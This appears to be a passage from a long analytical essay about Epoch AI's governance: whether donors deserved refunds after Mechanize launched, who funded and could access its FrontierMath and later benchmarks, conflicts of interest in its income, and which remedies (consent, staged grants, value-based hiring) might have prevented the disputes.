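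### Should Epoch have returned money?

A Forum commenter suggested that, without anyone having lied, Epoch's description of itself might have been accurate when it raised the money but out of date by the time it spent it. In February 2023 Epoch had asked for enough to last until September 2025. The commenter reasoned that if a donor would not have given so far ahead knowing how the organisation's views would change, Epoch might have to return the unspent money or pass it on to a group closer to the original purpose. By the same reasoning, a progressive campaign group that turned moderate should not keep spending progressives' money on its new cause.

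The commenter did not claim that Epoch owed anything. Its change was smaller than the campaign group's, and donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Another user asked when a change of direction would call for a refund, and whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently decided to concentrate on AI, should refund its donors too. The charity's change was public and its main funder may have supported it, but it is hard to set a general rule for such cases.

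The following is a rough estimate of how much money might have been at stake. When Mechanize launched, about five and a half months of the 2023 budget remained. At the planned rate of spending, that was about $1.6 million, or a quarter of what Epoch had asked for. Open Philanthropy had given about $0.85 million more than Epoch requested, which would raise the total to $2.4 million if Epoch had saved the excess. A later grant of $4.13 million covered two years, according to Good Ventures. About $2.1 million of it would have been left if it started in April 2024, as Epoch says, or $3.8 million if it started in February 2025, as Good Ventures says. Epoch's actual balance could have been quite different, since it also earned money from clients and may have spent faster or slower than planned.

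It is harder to say when the obligation would have begun. Sevilla wrote in January 2025 that he had been growing more sceptical for two years, so this began around the time of the appeal. With such a gradual change, there is no obvious date on which a director should stop spending and write to donors. Epoch was also still doing largely what it had said it would, which was collecting data, building benchmarks and forecasting AI progress, and the employees keenest to accelerate AI were leaving. A change in an organisation's work is a much stronger argument for refunds than a change in its director's view of that work.

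Long grants make this problem more likely. After Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and many charities lost funding they had been promised, people in effective altruism argued that organisations needed larger reserves, because a group that has to ask for money every year is too dependent on its funder. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that AI changes much faster than the fight against malaria, for example, so two years is a long time for a donor to trust that a group will keep the same outlook.

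Donors who gave shortly before the launch would have the best claim to a refund. In January 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, gave Epoch $600,000 for general support, and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Epoch can have spent very little of that by 17 April. Either donor would have had a reasonable case for a refund if he had believed he was paying for safety work, though Sevilla had explained Epoch's position publicly that same month. Neither is known to have asked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and another $451,000 that October.

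## What Epoch, its funders and others changed, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Epoch AI had promised only to disclose its sponsors and their access to data. In June, it also promised to own its future benchmarks and to treat AI companies equally, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company that wanted it. It said it would tell every contributor about the funding, whether or not they asked, and would not release a benchmark without clearly naming its funders. One reason for these changes was that OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, was the only AI company with access to it, and this had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

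### Who paid for the later benchmarks

Epoch has largely kept its word on disclosure. The table covers four benchmarks it released after the dispute.

| Benchmark | Who paid | Who owns it | Who has access | When the sponsor became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions | January 2025 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, 2026 | Schmidt Sciences (pilot), plus sales of checking programs | Epoch | Anyone can read the problems and buy the checking programs | At launch |
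| MirrorCode, April 2026 | METR | Not stated; Epoch and METR developed it together | Epoch keeps some tasks private | At launch |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | No sponsor named | Not applicable | Everyone | Not applicable |

The least change came with Tier 4, which OpenAI had commissioned before the June pledges. Epoch AI named the sponsor six months before release. It also published the split between shared and withheld problems alongside GPT-5 Pro's results, so readers could take the split into account. The benchmark's own page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, is vaguer, mentioning only OpenAI's "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". That is accurate but understates OpenAI's access, which included every private problem in Tiers 1–3 and most of the solutions.

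Open Problems follows the new policy closely. In the first line of its announcement, Epoch AI thanks Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, for a grant. Epoch sells only the verifiers, the programs that check a proposed solution, and has committed to selling them on the same terms to every buyer and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish the solution.

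By July 2026, Epoch AI had sold the verifiers to one customer, OpenAI. Epoch asks interested parties to email for terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a university group could afford the verifiers.

Giving developers equal terms addresses OpenAI's unfair advantage but not the concern about accelerating AI development. A developer could use a verifier as a grader in reinforcement learning, rewarding the attempts that pass. Epoch's published conditions cover notice and credit but don't mention training or hill-climbing. The risk was small when Epoch launched the pilot, because models generally solved the easier warm-up versions and made no progress on the real problems, and training on either would improve a model little. The verifiers will become more useful for training as models start to solve some of the problems some of the time.

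MirrorCode tests models on long coding jobs by having them rebuild an existing program, such as an interpreter or a compression tool, without seeing its source code. Epoch AI requires the new program's output to match the original's exactly, including on tests the model hasn't seen. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) states that METR funded and co-developed the project. METR doesn't sell AI models, so its money creates less of a conflict than OpenAI's did.

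Epoch AI published the problems and testing code for FrontierMath Erdős, which left little for a sponsor to own. In June 2025, Epoch was unsure whether to test models before their release because it feared that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned. It later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and was able to publish the failures as well as the successes. The model solved five conjectures but none of the 56 others on which it made 172 complete attempts.

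By October 2026 Epoch also had a benchmark called InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research. Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the answer as "not yet". People worried about acceleration have more reason to care who can run this test on unreleased models than who can run a mathematics test, because tuning a model to score higher on InnovationEval could directly improve its ability to help build its successor.

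### Tests that no developer sees in advance

The First Proof project, run by mathematicians, keeps its problems secret from every AI developer until the test. Contributors supply questions from their own research that they have already solved but never published. For the second batch, in 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and thirty expert referees graded the proofs double-blind. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right.

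This design would have prevented the dispute over OpenAI's access, but it takes a lot of work. Two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions, so grading ten problems took 78 to 117 reports, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. At that rate, grading four systems on the 300 problems OpenAI commissioned would take 2,400 to 3,600 reports. Ten problems are also too few to distinguish between similar systems. If a system's true success rate is 60%, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points.

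A FrontierMath contributor had suggested a cheaper version in early 2025: collect perhaps 30 new problems a month, test all the models immediately, and then publish the problems. At the rates Epoch advertised in 2024, the writers' fees would total $9,000 to $30,000 a month. Developers could train on the published problems but not on next month's. The results would again be noisy, because a score on 30 problems has a standard error of up to 9 points and one month's set might be harder than another's. Readers would need to pool several months of results to compare two good models.

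### Epoch's income and conflicts of interest

According to Epoch AI's published list of donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given it $47.8 million by October 2026. The other donations with stated amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving gave roughly 96% of the stated total. The list gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences.

Epoch names its clients but not how much they pay, so outsiders can't work out what share of its income comes from AI companies. Epoch says only that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It also says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients. The pricing should matter to donors, because if Epoch undercharged OpenAI or Google, part of their donations would in effect subsidise the company.

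Four major AI developers are on the client list: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The entry for Anthropic is a "small pilot for new benchmark" in 2024. Epoch AI did not include the pilot on the page it published in early 2025, perhaps because it fell below the $30,000 threshold under which Epoch may omit a client. Still, after the FrontierMath dispute, readers would have wanted to know that a second AI company had been involved in a benchmark.

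OpenAI's entries in the list of clients include a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. If this was the review behind the corrections of June 2026, then the company that owns most of FrontierMath helped make changes that sharply raised its own model's score. That alone doesn't make the corrections suspect, since a wrong answer key is wrong for every company's models. But OpenAI doesn't appear in the changelog on the benchmark's page, where someone comparing old and new scores would look before checking a list of clients.

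Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It expects these stocks to do well in the situations where its work matters most, which would give it more money when it needs it. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that Epoch profits when investors, some of whom read its research, become more optimistic about AI.

The funding page has no rule about employees' own shareholdings, outside work or plans to start a company, though Epoch may have internal rules it hasn't published. Such a rule would have been useful in April 2025, when Mechanize launched while Besiroglu and Erdil were still at Epoch. If Epoch had required them to report their plans and step back from related projects, they could still have left, but Epoch could have told its donors exactly what they worked on between reporting their plans and leaving.

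In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart described as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch rates each benchmark as verified or flawed, or says it has too little information to decide. Epoch found so many errors in FrontierMath that it has good reason to think the field needs these audits. But the project raises further questions about conflicts of interest, because Epoch will be judging tests that compete with its own, and some of its clients make the models being tested. Readers could better judge both the benchmark and the review if Epoch published, next to each verdict, who sponsored the benchmark and who holds its answers.

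### What the funders did

Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the two-year grant of $4,132,488 to February 2025, a month after the FrontierMath dispute and two months before Mechanize launched. Open Philanthropy lists it as "General Support (2025)". If that date is right, the funder knew about the dispute when it committed two more years of unrestricted money.

In early 2025, Epoch's funding page already dated the grant to April 2024. If Epoch is right, the decision came before FrontierMath's launch, so it can't show how Open Philanthropy reacted to the news. Epoch's date fits its other large grants of the period, which came in April 2023 and April 2025. Open Philanthropy may have decided in 2024 and recorded the award in 2025.

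In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch a much smaller grant, of $70,000, to improve FrontierMath itself. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* reproduces the grant's stated purpose, which was to hold a tournament measuring how human mathematicians do on some of the problems, and to run tests to help ensure that the benchmark captured everything models could do. Epoch had by then said publicly that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned, so a budget for reducing risks from AI was helping to improve a test that belonged largely to an AI developer. Although the grant was small and the public would also benefit from the human scores, it is a more direct case of safety money going into something OpenAI could use than anything critics found in the accounts of Mechanize.

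Epoch seems to have kept its main funder, Coefficient Giving, through both disputes. By Epoch's figures, Coefficient Giving gave it $26.1 million in 2026, more than in all previous years together. Of this, $2.74 million was for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 was for computing, and the rest was general support. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have commented publicly on either dispute.

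### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Written limits on data use could have helped with FrontierMath but not with Mechanize. A contract could have let OpenAI test finished models while forbidding it to train on the problems or use them to choose between versions. OpenAI would probably have accepted the ban on training, since it wanted a test its models hadn't trained on. The ban on comparing versions would have been harder to get, because such comparisons are much of what makes a private benchmark worth paying for, and Epoch might have lost its sponsor. Outsiders would also have had little chance of detecting a breach. Withholding problems, as Epoch did with 20 in Tier 4, is safer because it doesn't depend on OpenAI keeping to an agreement.

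If Epoch had asked for contributors' informed consent, the mathematicians would not have had their grievance, and Epoch would have lost little except the contributors who refused. Asking would not have changed OpenAI's access. If 10 of the 60 mathematicians had refused, Epoch could have looked for 10 others. It also would not have stopped three employees who wanted to start Mechanize.

Smaller or staged grants would let a funder leave sooner. A charity that receives $4.13 million at the start of a two-year grant and spends it evenly holds about $2.1 million on average, compared with about $0.5 million if the money comes in instalments every six months. Such grants would have limited the donors' exposure but wouldn't have stopped Mechanize, which had its own investors. They would also have made Epoch less independent. Sevilla had turned down topics suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff, which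 is easier to do with two years of funding in the bank than when the next instalment is a few months away.

Smaller grants might have made things worse for FrontierMath. Epoch went to OpenAI after approaching several potential funders. The 300 problems cost between $0.2 million and $1.1 million to make, on the earlier rough estimate, and Open Philanthropy could have afforded that. Schmidt Sciences later supported the Open Problems pilot without taking ownership. A larger grant, on condition that no developer received the answers, would have prevented the dispute over access.

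A funder could also review the whole organisation, not only its proposal, by asking about its clients, its contracts and its staff's views on acceleration. With FrontierMath, the obstacle was Epoch's confidentiality agreement. The LessWrong reader who wanted Epoch to make binding commitments suggested getting round this by asking organisations whether they had undisclosed funders and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". In the autumn of 2024, an answer of "yes" or "can't reply" would have alerted a donor that Epoch could not truthfully say "no".

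Such a review would also have revealed the Mechanize founders' views, which they were fairly open about. Open Philanthropy probably would not have acted on them, since it wanted good forecasts and kept funding Epoch after Sevilla had publicly favoured faster development. The main drawback is that staff who know a funder is reviewing their opinions may keep unpopular ones to themselves.

Hiring for shared values is the remedy that most directly addresses the founding of Mechanize. It might have kept Mechanize's founders out of Epoch, though people's values can change after they are hired, as Sevilla's views on risk did. It would probably not have prevented the OpenAI deal, because someone very worried about AI could still have thought a hard public benchmark was worth the compromise.

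Leong urged forecasting organisations to be more careful about whom they hired. A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, argued that Epoch had to either accept that some employees would regard a company automating labour as harmless, or hire only people who expected dangerous AI soon and get forecasts biased towards that conclusion. David Mathers replied that Epoch could also hire people who expect advanced AI to come late but think it dangerous, or people who, like him, think extinction unlikely but consider even a 1 in 1,000 chance very bad. Leong said he had never proposed hiring only people who expected AI soon.

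Mathers was right that someone can hold one of the two opinions without the other, but selecting people for one can still distort the group's view on the other. Suppose ten forecasters expect transformative AI in 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2042, 2045 and 2050. Their median is 2036. If the three with the latest dates are also the three who favour acceleration, rejecting them for their values moves the median to 2033, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Mechanize's founders did both forecast late dates and favour acceleration. Their dates now look too late, but Epoch's other forecasters were better off having to answer their arguments.

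Another commenter worried more about money, arguing that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic, and that this can skew a field's beliefs even if everyone in it is honest. Someone else suggested that a strong attraction to money might be a better warning sign than a person's philosophical views. If so, Epoch could require staff to disclose their financial interests and any talks with investors or AI companies, and take them off projects where those interests mattered. Staff would lose some privacy and Epoch might lose a few recruits, but it could go on employing sceptics.
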